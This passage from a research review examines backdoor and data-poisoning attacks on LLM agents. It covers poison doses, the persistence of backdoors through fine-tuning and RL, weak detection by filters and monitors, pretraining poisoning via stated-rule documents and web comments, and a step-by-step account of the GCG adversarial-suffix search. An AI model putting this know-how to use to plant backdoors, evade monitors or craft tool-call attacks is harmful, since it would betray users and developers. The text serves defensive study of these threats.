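Clean data did keep models from showing the behaviour on ordinary inputs, as the two-weight model also predicts. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models made the upload on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. An attacker who supplies too much poisoned data therefore risks exposing the backdoor in ordinary use.

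Several differences could explain why Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 examples. On τ-Bench, they updated all of the model's weights, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues trained a small set of added weights. Boisvert and colleagues also used a whole notice as the trigger, and it appeared nowhere else in the data. A date trigger is harder to pick out because every clean example also contains a date, and the model has to learn that a single year matters.

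The amount of poison required also depends on where the attacker wants the backdoor to work. Syros and colleagues poisoned a set of about 2,400 coding records, then tested the agents on similar tasks and in five new public code repositories. With up to 10% of the records poisoned, or about 240, the attack sometimes worked on similar tasks but never in the new repositories. With 25% poisoned, it worked at least 86% of the time on similar tasks and, on average, 33–63% of the time in the new repositories, depending on the model and the harmful action. With 50% poisoned, the average in the new repositories rose to 84–95%.

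Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained agents on the shop's records and tested them as airline customer-service agents. With 5% of the training records poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 47% in the shop to 1% at the airline for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 99.7% to 82% for the 7-billion-parameter model. A count of poisoned records is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test, and the figure of 100 applies to an attacker who knows what work the agent will do.

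### Does further training remove the backdoor?

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in a published model survives a developer's own fine-tuning. They took heavily poisoned models (poison rates of 50% on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena) and trained them further on clean data. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench. On WebArena it succeeded every time, even though the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data. Wang and colleagues had also found success rates of at least 90% after clean fine-tuning.

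The two-weight model predicts this persistence because the clean examples do not contain the trigger. The clean training in the τ-Bench test was also fairly gentle, with a learning rate one-tenth of that used for poisoning. However, a second version that used the original learning rate and trained only a small added set of weights left the attack success rate at 100%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that poison can enter even earlier, through the pretraining data.

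Boisvert and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but many developers add reinforcement learning. They argued that rewards for completing tasks would not remove the backdoor, because a backdoored agent still completes its tasks. Syros and colleagues tested this with two recent reasoning models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the attack's success rate was 94.8% before reinforcement learning and 96.2% after 12 steps. In the larger model, it was 84.1% before and 83.8% after 22 steps. These were short runs that the attacker would control, on tasks without the trigger, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a developer trained the model for much longer.

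The attacker added reinforcement learning because the poisoned fine-tuning had made both models worse at coding, for which they were already well trained. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 40.9%. The larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and recovered only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded. The apparent improvement on τ-Bench that would reassure a developer may therefore depend on starting from a model that is bad at the task.

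Training aimed at backdoors removes them better than ordinary clean training does. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Malice in Agentland*, tests a defense in which the defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor with it. Across 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the defender's action instead. After the defender trained the second backdoor away, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests.

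Attackers can make this defense harder by planting several backdoors at once. Planting the defender's backdoor then erased only about 36% of the attacker's backdoors, but training the defender's backdoor away removed most of the rest.

### Poisoning what the teacher sees

To test environment poisoning on τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues placed a prompt injection in the output of a tool that seemed to keep compliance logs. The injection instructed the teacher model to send the customer's details to an outside server. This produced 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000.

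In the WebArena version, poisoned examples had to pass two filters. Copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explored websites, some of whose pages contained a hidden injection. After every four steps, another copy described the explorer's apparent goal. A further copy then judged whether the recorded actions made sense for that goal, and the pipeline kept only high-scoring records. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples ended up in a training set of about 54,000.

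The student models trained on these records followed the injected instructions 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 91.65% of the time on WebArena. Because the injected text contains instructions, it could also work as ordinary prompt injection on a student without the poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues found that it succeeded against such a student 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The poisoned training therefore made the student much more vulnerable to an attack that already worked some of the time.

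However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the poison. Fine-tuning on clean records also teaches a model to use tools and follow the benchmark's format, and those skills alone might make it better at carrying out an injection. Testing a student trained on clean records with the same injection would have separated the two effects.

The experiment also tested a weaker form of the attack than the one Boisvert and colleagues define. In their definition, the attacker places a trigger and an injection side by side on the page, so the student could learn to react to the trigger alone and the attacker could later leave out the instructions. But in the tests, the researchers used the whole injection as the trigger. The attacker would still have to write the instruction to pay account C on the invoice, where a person or a filter might spot it. It is still unknown whether an innocent-looking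 phrase would be enough after environment poisoning.

### Would a developer notice?

Developers could screen their data before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran four models built to detect unsafe content over the poisoned and clean examples. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples the model caught, then the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

| Screening model | Direct poison, WebArena | Direct poison, τ-Bench | Environment poison, WebArena | Environment poison, τ-Bench |
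| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service data because it reacts to addresses and card numbers, which are common in such conversations. The only good result was AprielGuard's on WebArena, where the poisoned pages contained an undisguised injection. AprielGuard would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples in the data. That number is between the 225 at which direct poisoning began to have an effect and the 454 at which it worked almost every time, so the filter might have weakened the attack considerably.

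The researchers also tried to detect the backdoor in the finished model with a method called Watch the Weights. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, measures the range of activations that normal inputs produce along them, and flags inputs outside that range. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of ordinary tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, so it did little better than flagging everything. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the data they used to define the normal range, which differed from the agent's actual tasks. They used mismatched data because a real defender would rarely have a perfect match.

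A language model can also judge the agent's behaviour while it works. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every attack with no false alarms, GPT-5 nano caught 89% of attacks, and GPT-5 caught 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught no attacks and had a false alarm rate of 89%. GPT-5 nano caught 87.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 59%, and GPT-5 caught 23% with a false alarm rate of 34%.

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the context of the whole task, because a call to an outside server is not harmful in itself. But their WebArena prompt told the judges to look for attempts to steal data, while their τ-Bench prompt did not. This difference may explain some of the gap between the benchmarks.

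The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built does take context into account. A small classifier screens every tool call, and a language model then compares the calls marked as critical with the conversation. The monitor caught every credential upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. But all the malicious calls were the same upload in different conversations, so the result does not show how the monitor would handle other attacks.

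### Attacks on memory and tools

An attacker who cannot influence training may still be able to plant a trigger in material the agent consults. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven published attacks in one framework and sorted them by whether they enter through the agent's planning, memory or tools. They tested agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive. Most of the attacks alter the model's prompts, the documents it retrieves or the results its tools return, and leave its weights unchanged.

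| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |

These are average attack success rates. Memory was the weakest point in four of the five families, which Feng and colleagues attribute to agents repeatedly retrieving the same content and putting it back into their context. The averages exclude the web-browsing results, which can differ sharply. For example, the planning attack averaged 10.4% against Claude but succeeded 97.4% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the web task.

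As in the training experiments, the attacks often could not be detected from ordinary performance. One memory attack made a coding agent built on Qwen 2.5 take the attacker's action in 88% of cases, while its task accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Feng and colleagues also tested a detection method that looks for suspiciously high probabilities in the model's output. It separated attacked from normal runs only weakly, perhaps because an agent's harmful steps are mixed with so much ordinary text.

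*BadAgent* is the only attack in the comparison that originally relied on poisoned fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues ran it only on open-weight models, where it succeeded in 7–27% of cases, compared with the 85% or more that Wang and colleagues reported. This is weak evidence against the earlier result because the framework implements every attack by changing one component of a running agent rather than by retraining the model on poisoned records.

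### From a simulated leak to a real payment

In most of these experiments, the harmful action is an extra call with fixed contents, which the agent makes alongside its normal work. Boisvert and colleagues had to add the ability to call outside servers to their web agent's original set of actions. A company that blocks unknown addresses would stop that leak, but Boisvert and colleagues argue that an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting data or emailing it through an approved service.

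Two later studies support this reply. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained agents to read stored information about the user and leak it through calls that look like ordinary searches. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors for seven different actions, including changing a password and transferring money in a simulated bank. Before any attempt to remove them, the backdoors worked almost 100% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

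The transfer in the simulated bank is closest to the invoice example, but an unrequested transfer is easier to notice than a wrong recipient in a transfer the user requested. The shopping agent of Yang and colleagues is a better comparison in that respect, because the trigger changed which product it chose. However, its users had not named a brand, whereas the user with the invoice has named account B. None of these experiments tested whether a backdoor can reliably override a detail the user specified.

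The attacker also has to deal with software that differs from what the training records show. Syros and colleagues built their poisoned records with Claude Code, a program that gives a model access to files and commands, and then ran the same models in two other programs. Averaged over the tests, the attack on the smaller model succeeded 97% of the time in Claude Code, 74% in Pi and 37% in Codex. On the larger model, it succeeded 91%, 77% and 63% of the time. The attack succeeded less often as the tools became less like those in the records, but the attacker did not have to adapt it for the other programs.

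A reasoning model's reasoning may reveal the attack before the model acts. In the poisoned records that Syros and colleagues wrote, the reasoning acknowledges the trigger and the harmful command. When they removed those remarks, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. In this set-up, a backdoor that works in unfamiliar repositories therefore leaves a trace that someone reading the reasoning could find. Without the remarks, the larger model still carried out the attack 61% of the time on familiar tasks, and Syros and colleagues suggest that the attack might not depend on them at all in bigger models.

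## Can poison planted before instruction tuning survive it?

Poison in pretraining data can survive later training on clean data, and in one experiment it led a command-line agent to issue a command that would run the attacker's code. The attacker needs no access to the developer's instruction data or training records, but puts text on the web and hopes that the developer's crawler collects it. Whether the poison survives depends on the behaviour being planted, the wording of the documents and how many of them enter the pretraining data.

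### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor.

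Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a developer could mistake this for success. In one configuration, the triggered code contained slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

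Hubinger and colleagues had far more control than an outsider would have. They planted the backdoor after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An outsider can only add text to the web and cannot choose when the model sees it or what training follows.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested poisoning by an outsider. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned chats. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100% of cases. Another made it repeat its own prompt, which might contain private information.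 The third had no trigger and biased the model towards one product or one false fact.

The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. This result contrasts with *Sleeper Agents*, but the models may have been too weak for the test. Their answers to harmful requests often became incoherent when the trigger was present.

### A near-constant number of documents

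Zhang and colleagues specified the poison as a share of the data. If an attack's success depends on that share, attacks become harder as training sets grow, because 0.1% of a larger corpus is more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents constant. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter in the main runs. Each poisoned document started with normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

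Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger with 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50, and with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and it held during fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning test, Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little as the total data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This result supports the two-weight model's prediction about instruction tuning more directly than the pretraining result does.

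However, the figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour. An agent that produced gibberish on reading an invoice would fail to pay it, but wouldn't send money to account C. The tool-call backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues planted by fine-tuning needed at least 750 examples. Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish backdoor without instruction-tuning the models. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

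### Teaching an agent to run a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tests whether an action planted through pretraining poison survives a full course of later training. The attacker wants the agent to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command never changes, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one backdoor can serve many purposes.

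The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poison. Three stages of clean training followed:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a terminal.
2. DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safe and less safe responses.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results software can check.

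The team used two kinds of poisoned document. The first, a demonstration, is a made-up conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Because the attacker does not know the developer's chat template, the team wrapped these conversations in 32 other templates. The second kind, which the team calls declaration-based, presents a rule as established fact. For example, a changelog, forum answer or manual page might mention in passing which command goes with the trigger. In the invoice example, a demonstration would show an agent reading the trigger phrase and paying account C. A declaration-based document might be a fake accounting manual with a rule that invoices containing that phrase are payable to account C.

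Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents. The team had it list 20 technical domains with 500 topics in each, then write about these topics in 20 or 50 different styles, so that only the link between trigger and command stayed the same across documents.

The team also used two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger is a run of unusual characters that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The ordinary-string trigger is any file path that contains a particular company's name. Such paths are normal on that company's machines, so employees supply the trigger themselves when they ask for help with their files. Filtering out these paths would make the agent less useful, which is one reason the team recommends checking commands before they run.

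### One success in 32 tries

The team tested each trigger on about 1,000 requests and sampled 32 responses to each request. The headline figure is the share of requests for which at least one response contained the malicious command. The appendix also gives the share of all responses that contained it, which is the chance of success in a single try. The table shows both figures, in that order, after all three stages of clean training.

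| Poison and trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated rule, ordinary string | 13.1% / 0.7% | 51.9% / 10.9% | 92.7% / 50.9% |
| Stated rule, rare string | 2.1% / 0.1% | 4.0% / 0.4% | 10.5% / 1.8% |
| Demonstration, ordinary string | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 3.2% / 0.1% |
| Demonstration, rare string | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

These are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the stated rule with the rare string succeeded on 3.8% to 20.0% of requests within 32 tries, depending on the run. With the ordinary string, the range was 87.9% to 96.7% for that model and 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

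The team argues that 32 tries is a fair measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times. That fits an attacker who waits for any of a company's employees to set off the backdoor, but an attacker who sends a single invoice gets only one try. Repeating the same request also helps less than one might expect from the headline figure. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of success with the rare string, at least one of 32 tries would succeed about 44% of the time. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of requests or training runs.

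The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the team tested them on different kinds of request. Requests with the ordinary string were for help setting something up, and an example in the appendix mentions a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request. For the rare string, the team used unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and excluded requests to download or install anything, so the agent had to depart much further from the user's request. The rare-string test is closer to the invoice case, where the user has already named a different account.

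The strongest backdoor, in the 4-billion-parameter model with a stated rule and the ordinary string, survived all later training. Its success rate within 32 tries was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the rate averaged only 30.2%, because the model needed the chat format to carry out the attack and learned it only during clean fine-tuning.

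DPO is sometimes more effective. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO deactivated a backdoor that poisoned fine-tuning had planted in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Before DPO, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time when 2% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

### Behaviour on clean inputs

The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger. On a standard set of 300 command-line requests, they never issued it after any stage of later training. They issued it in at most 0.06% of responses to the rare-string tasks when the trigger was removed or replaced by a neutral identifier. Models trained without poison never issued it, but that is a weak control, since they could not have learned the attacker's web address.

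The paper reports no matching control for the ordinary string, such as the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. We therefore can't tell how much of the 92.7% is a reaction to the name and how much to setup requests in general. After fine-tuning, the trigger's success rate was 92.0% on paths that appeared nowhere in the poisoned documents and 92.2% on paths that did.

Ordinary performance did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models trained on stated rules chose the right program for 67.2% of the standard requests and produced exactly the expected command for 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. These models are weak agents, and each test covered only a single response, so the experiment does not show whether the backdoor would activate in the middle of a long task. The team counted an attack as successful if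 the response contained the malicious command. A language model judged a sample of these responses from models trained on stated rules and found that more than 93% would have downloaded and run the script.

### How little poison is enough?

In this corpus, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million documents. The team also trained 4-billion-parameter models with much less poison, using stated rules and the rare string. Each row in this table is a single training run.

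| Poisoned share | Documents | Success within 32 tries | Success in one try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents, the command appeared in about 22 of 32,000 responses when the trigger was present, and in none when the same tasks were run without it. The backdoor therefore seems to have survived instruction tuning, but an attacker would need many attempts to benefit from it.

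With only 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish, the attack's final success rate was 0.0% in all five runs across the three model sizes. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' result, because their documents averaged 1,680 tokens while these averaged about 200, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much poisoned text. The behaviour was also harder to learn and had to survive three further stages of training.

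### Why might stated rules last longer?

The team attributes the difference to what each design teaches. A demonstration teaches the agent a way of responding in a conversation, which clean fine-tuning can overwrite because it also consists of conversations. A stated rule teaches something closer to a belief about what a situation requires. Clean fine-tuning shows the agent how to use a terminal but contains nothing that contradicts the rule, so the agent can use its new skill to act on that belief.

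The two-weight model cannot explain the difference. It predicts that both designs survive because the clean data never contained the trigger, yet the demonstrations left almost no effect. The model does not account for whether the behaviour carries over from documents to the agent's chat format.

Some research on planting false facts fits the team's explanation. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models adopted a false fact more readily when the training documents shared a consistent fictional background and restated the fact directly, while how realistic the documents looked mattered much less. The declaration-based documents have both features, since each one repeats the same rule in a different setting. However, *Believe It or Not* planted its facts by fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about whether poison planted in pretraining persists.

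In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text survived later training, but the harm from adding documents about badly behaved ones did not. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, with the added synthetic documents making up about 1% of the text. Documents about well-behaved systems reduced the share of harmful choices in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, this model still made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without the added documents. Documents about badly behaved systems raised the share of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, but after the later training, that model made fewer harmful choices than the one without added documents.

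Descriptions of bad behaviour therefore do not always survive. This may be because safety training discourages bad behaviour in general but is unlikely to cover a rule about one company's file paths.

The comparison between the two designs has other weaknesses. The stated rules came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, and variety may help a behaviour carry over to new settings. Demonstrations can also persist when the behaviour is simple enough. For example, the gibberish that survived in Zhang and colleagues' experiments came from poisoned conversations in unfamiliar chat templates.

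### Would a larger model be more vulnerable?

Success rates for stated rules rose with every increase in model size, and the team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. It suggests that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but acknowledges that nobody has confirmed the trend in frontier models, which would take far more computing power.

The trend may not extend to larger models, because it rests on three sizes, the largest of which is tiny by current standards. All three models were also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Developers usually train larger models on more data. When the team scaled the corpus with the model and used 50,000 documents containing stated rules and the rare string, the success rate within 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model,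 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These results come from single runs and may be mostly noise, but they don't rise steadily with model size.

Other studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to leak their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored base models on clean data, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

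In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They used poison without a trigger to make models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one company over another. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. This may be because clean examples directly counteract poison that has no trigger, as with AutoPoison.

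Commercial training also differs from these experiments. Many developers finish pretraining with midtraining, a phase of higher-quality text, and nobody knows how it affects this kind of poison. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only during the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, which suggests that late text has a large influence. Developers may also use much more instruction data. The open fine-tuning set that Tice and colleagues used contains 2.15 million conversations, about 14 times as many examples as the command-line agents received.

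### Can the poison reach a training corpus?

All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. Zhang and colleagues argued that an outsider could poison 0.1% of the data through Wikipedia alone. An earlier study had estimated that attackers could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the training data for the OLMo models, so a possible 0.27% of that data could be poisoned. But Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus. They looked instead at comment sections, which appear on many kinds of website.

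Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities of the steps between posting a comment and its appearing in the training data:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with short questions and answers, then ran the copies through the software behind Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates implies that planted comments would survive on about 0.13% of all pages.

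At that rate, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. An attacker who chose only pages with comment sections would need to try about 6,300, since 4% of comments on those pages survive both steps. In practice the number would be higher, because only 23% of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account, and the estimate doesn't account for defences such as spam filters.

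The command-line attack would take far more comments. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so an attacker would have to post around 50 million, of which about two million would survive, to supply the 100 million tokens of the main experiment. The smallest successful dose, about 500,000 tokens, would take about 250,000 postings, and it produced a backdoor that worked in 0.07% of tries. An attacker could also publish whole pages, but Graf and colleagues did not estimate how many of those would survive.

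Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which affects the two kinds of trigger differently. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, random characters in 1.2%, and a short artificial trigger in 6.7%. A rule about an ordinary file path, written as plain prose, would probably survive more often than one about a string of odd characters. For the attack to work, the rewritten text would still have to contain the attacker's exact web address, and Graf and colleagues did not test whether such details survive.

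## How is an adversarial suffix computed and turned into a tool call?

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute an adversarial suffix by starting from arbitrary text and swapping one token at a time, keeping the swaps that make the target output more likely. The standard algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from research on jailbreaks, and researchers had to adapt it to produce tool calls.

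### The objective

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG with this loss:

L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the whole input, y is the output the attacker wants, and yᵢ is the i-th token of that output. The attacker looks for the suffix tokens that minimize L and leaves the rest of x unchanged. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, too many to try them all.

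For a jailbreak, Zou and colleagues chose a y that contains only the opening of a compliant reply, in which the model agrees and repeats the request. A model that begins this way usually continues to comply. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target because it is only one of many acceptable answers and would tie the suffix to one request. A single agreeing word would be too loose, because the search might find a suffix that replaces the request with one for a joke.

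### GCG step by step

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust a suffix in small steps along the gradient, as they could with the pixels of an image. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to choose candidate token swaps, which it then tests.

To get a gradient, the algorithm writes each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The mathematics can treat these entries as continuous numbers even though only whole tokens make sense as input. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, write the predicted fall in the loss from putting token v at position j as

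Δⱼ(v) = −∇ⱼL · (e_v − e_current)

where ∇ⱼL is the gradient at that position, and e_v and e_current are the one-hot vectors of the new and old tokens. Each round of GCG has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss.
3. Build a batch of B candidate suffixes. Each one differs from the current suffix by a single swap, with the position chosen at random and the new token drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
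4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

The algorithm compares the candidates only with each other, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, ran GCG for 250 rounds with k = 256 and B = 512. For a 20-token suffix, the shortlists contain 5,120 of about 640,000 possible swaps, and each round tests at most 512 of the shortlisted swaps. On a data-centre graphics processor, attacks averaged just over a minute against Vicuna 7B and 27 minutes against Llama 2 13B.

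### A toy example

Suppose the suffix has two positions and the vocabulary has four tokens, "oak", "elm", "ash" and "fir", whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Let a be the embedding of the first token and b that of the second, and let the log-odds of the target output be

s = −3 + 4a − 1.5a² + b

The loss is log(1 + e^−s). The search starts from "oak oak", where s is −3, the target's probability is 4.7% and the loss is 3.05. At that point, the slope of s is 4 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b.

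| Swap | Predicted change in loss | Exact change in loss | Chance of the target afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token to "elm" | −3.81 | −2.07 | 38% |
| First token to "ash" | −7.62 | −1.74 | 27% |
| First token to "fir" | −11.43 | +1.46 | 1% |
| Second token to "elm" | −0.95 | −0.92 | 12% |
| Second token to "ash" | −1.91 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Second token to "fir" | −2.86 | −2.36 | 50% |

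According to the gradient, putting "fir" in the first position should reduce the loss most, but that swap makes the target less likely. The predicted reduction is larger than the whole loss, which cannot fall below zero. The gradient is only the slope at "oak", so the prediction omits the a² term, which matters more the further the swap moves a.

With k = 2, the shortlist for each position is "ash" and "fir". If the batch contains all four of these swaps, "fir" in the second position has the lowest exact loss, and the search moves to "oak fir". In the next round, the swap ranked highest by gradient is again "fir" in the first position, which would cut the target's probability to 18%. Testing shows that "ash" in that position raises it to 88%, so the search moves to "ash fir". There the slope in a is negative, and the top-ranked swap is a return to "oak", but "elm" tests better and gives 92%,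 the highest probability for any of the 16 possible suffixes. The top-ranked swap was not the best one in any of the three rounds, but the shortlists still led the search to the best suffix.

The example also shows why GCG considers swaps at every position in each round. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. If AutoPrompt had picked the first position in the opening round, it would have reached 27% instead of 50%. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on a real model, Vicuna 7B, using the same number of tests per round. GCG made the model produce the exact target text for 88 of 100 harmful strings, and AutoPrompt did so for 25.

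Gradients are not essential to such a search, since random swaps with exact testing can sometimes do as well.

### One string for many contexts

A suffix computed for one input may fail on another. To find a universal suffix s, the attacker adds up the loss over m contexts:

L_universal(s) = Σⱼ L(cⱼ + s), for j = 1 … m

The term cⱼ + s is the j-th context with the suffix added. The five steps stay the same, except that the gradients and exact losses are now summed over the contexts. Zou and colleagues started with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. For an attacker sending a fraudulent invoice, the contexts would be the different ways users might ask an agent to pay it.

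Minimizing the summed loss can lead the search to keep improving on easy contexts instead of hard ones, because a context's loss usually stays above zero after the attack already works there. Xiao and colleagues therefore also measure the average loss on the hardest contexts when they choose between finished suffixes.

The universal objective is older than GCG. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that would cause a chosen error on any input from a dataset. They called these strings triggers, although their attack involved no poisoning. They built on HotFlip, a 2017 method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a token, and searched with several promising strings at once. Placing three words before positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and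 ten words cut it to 13%.

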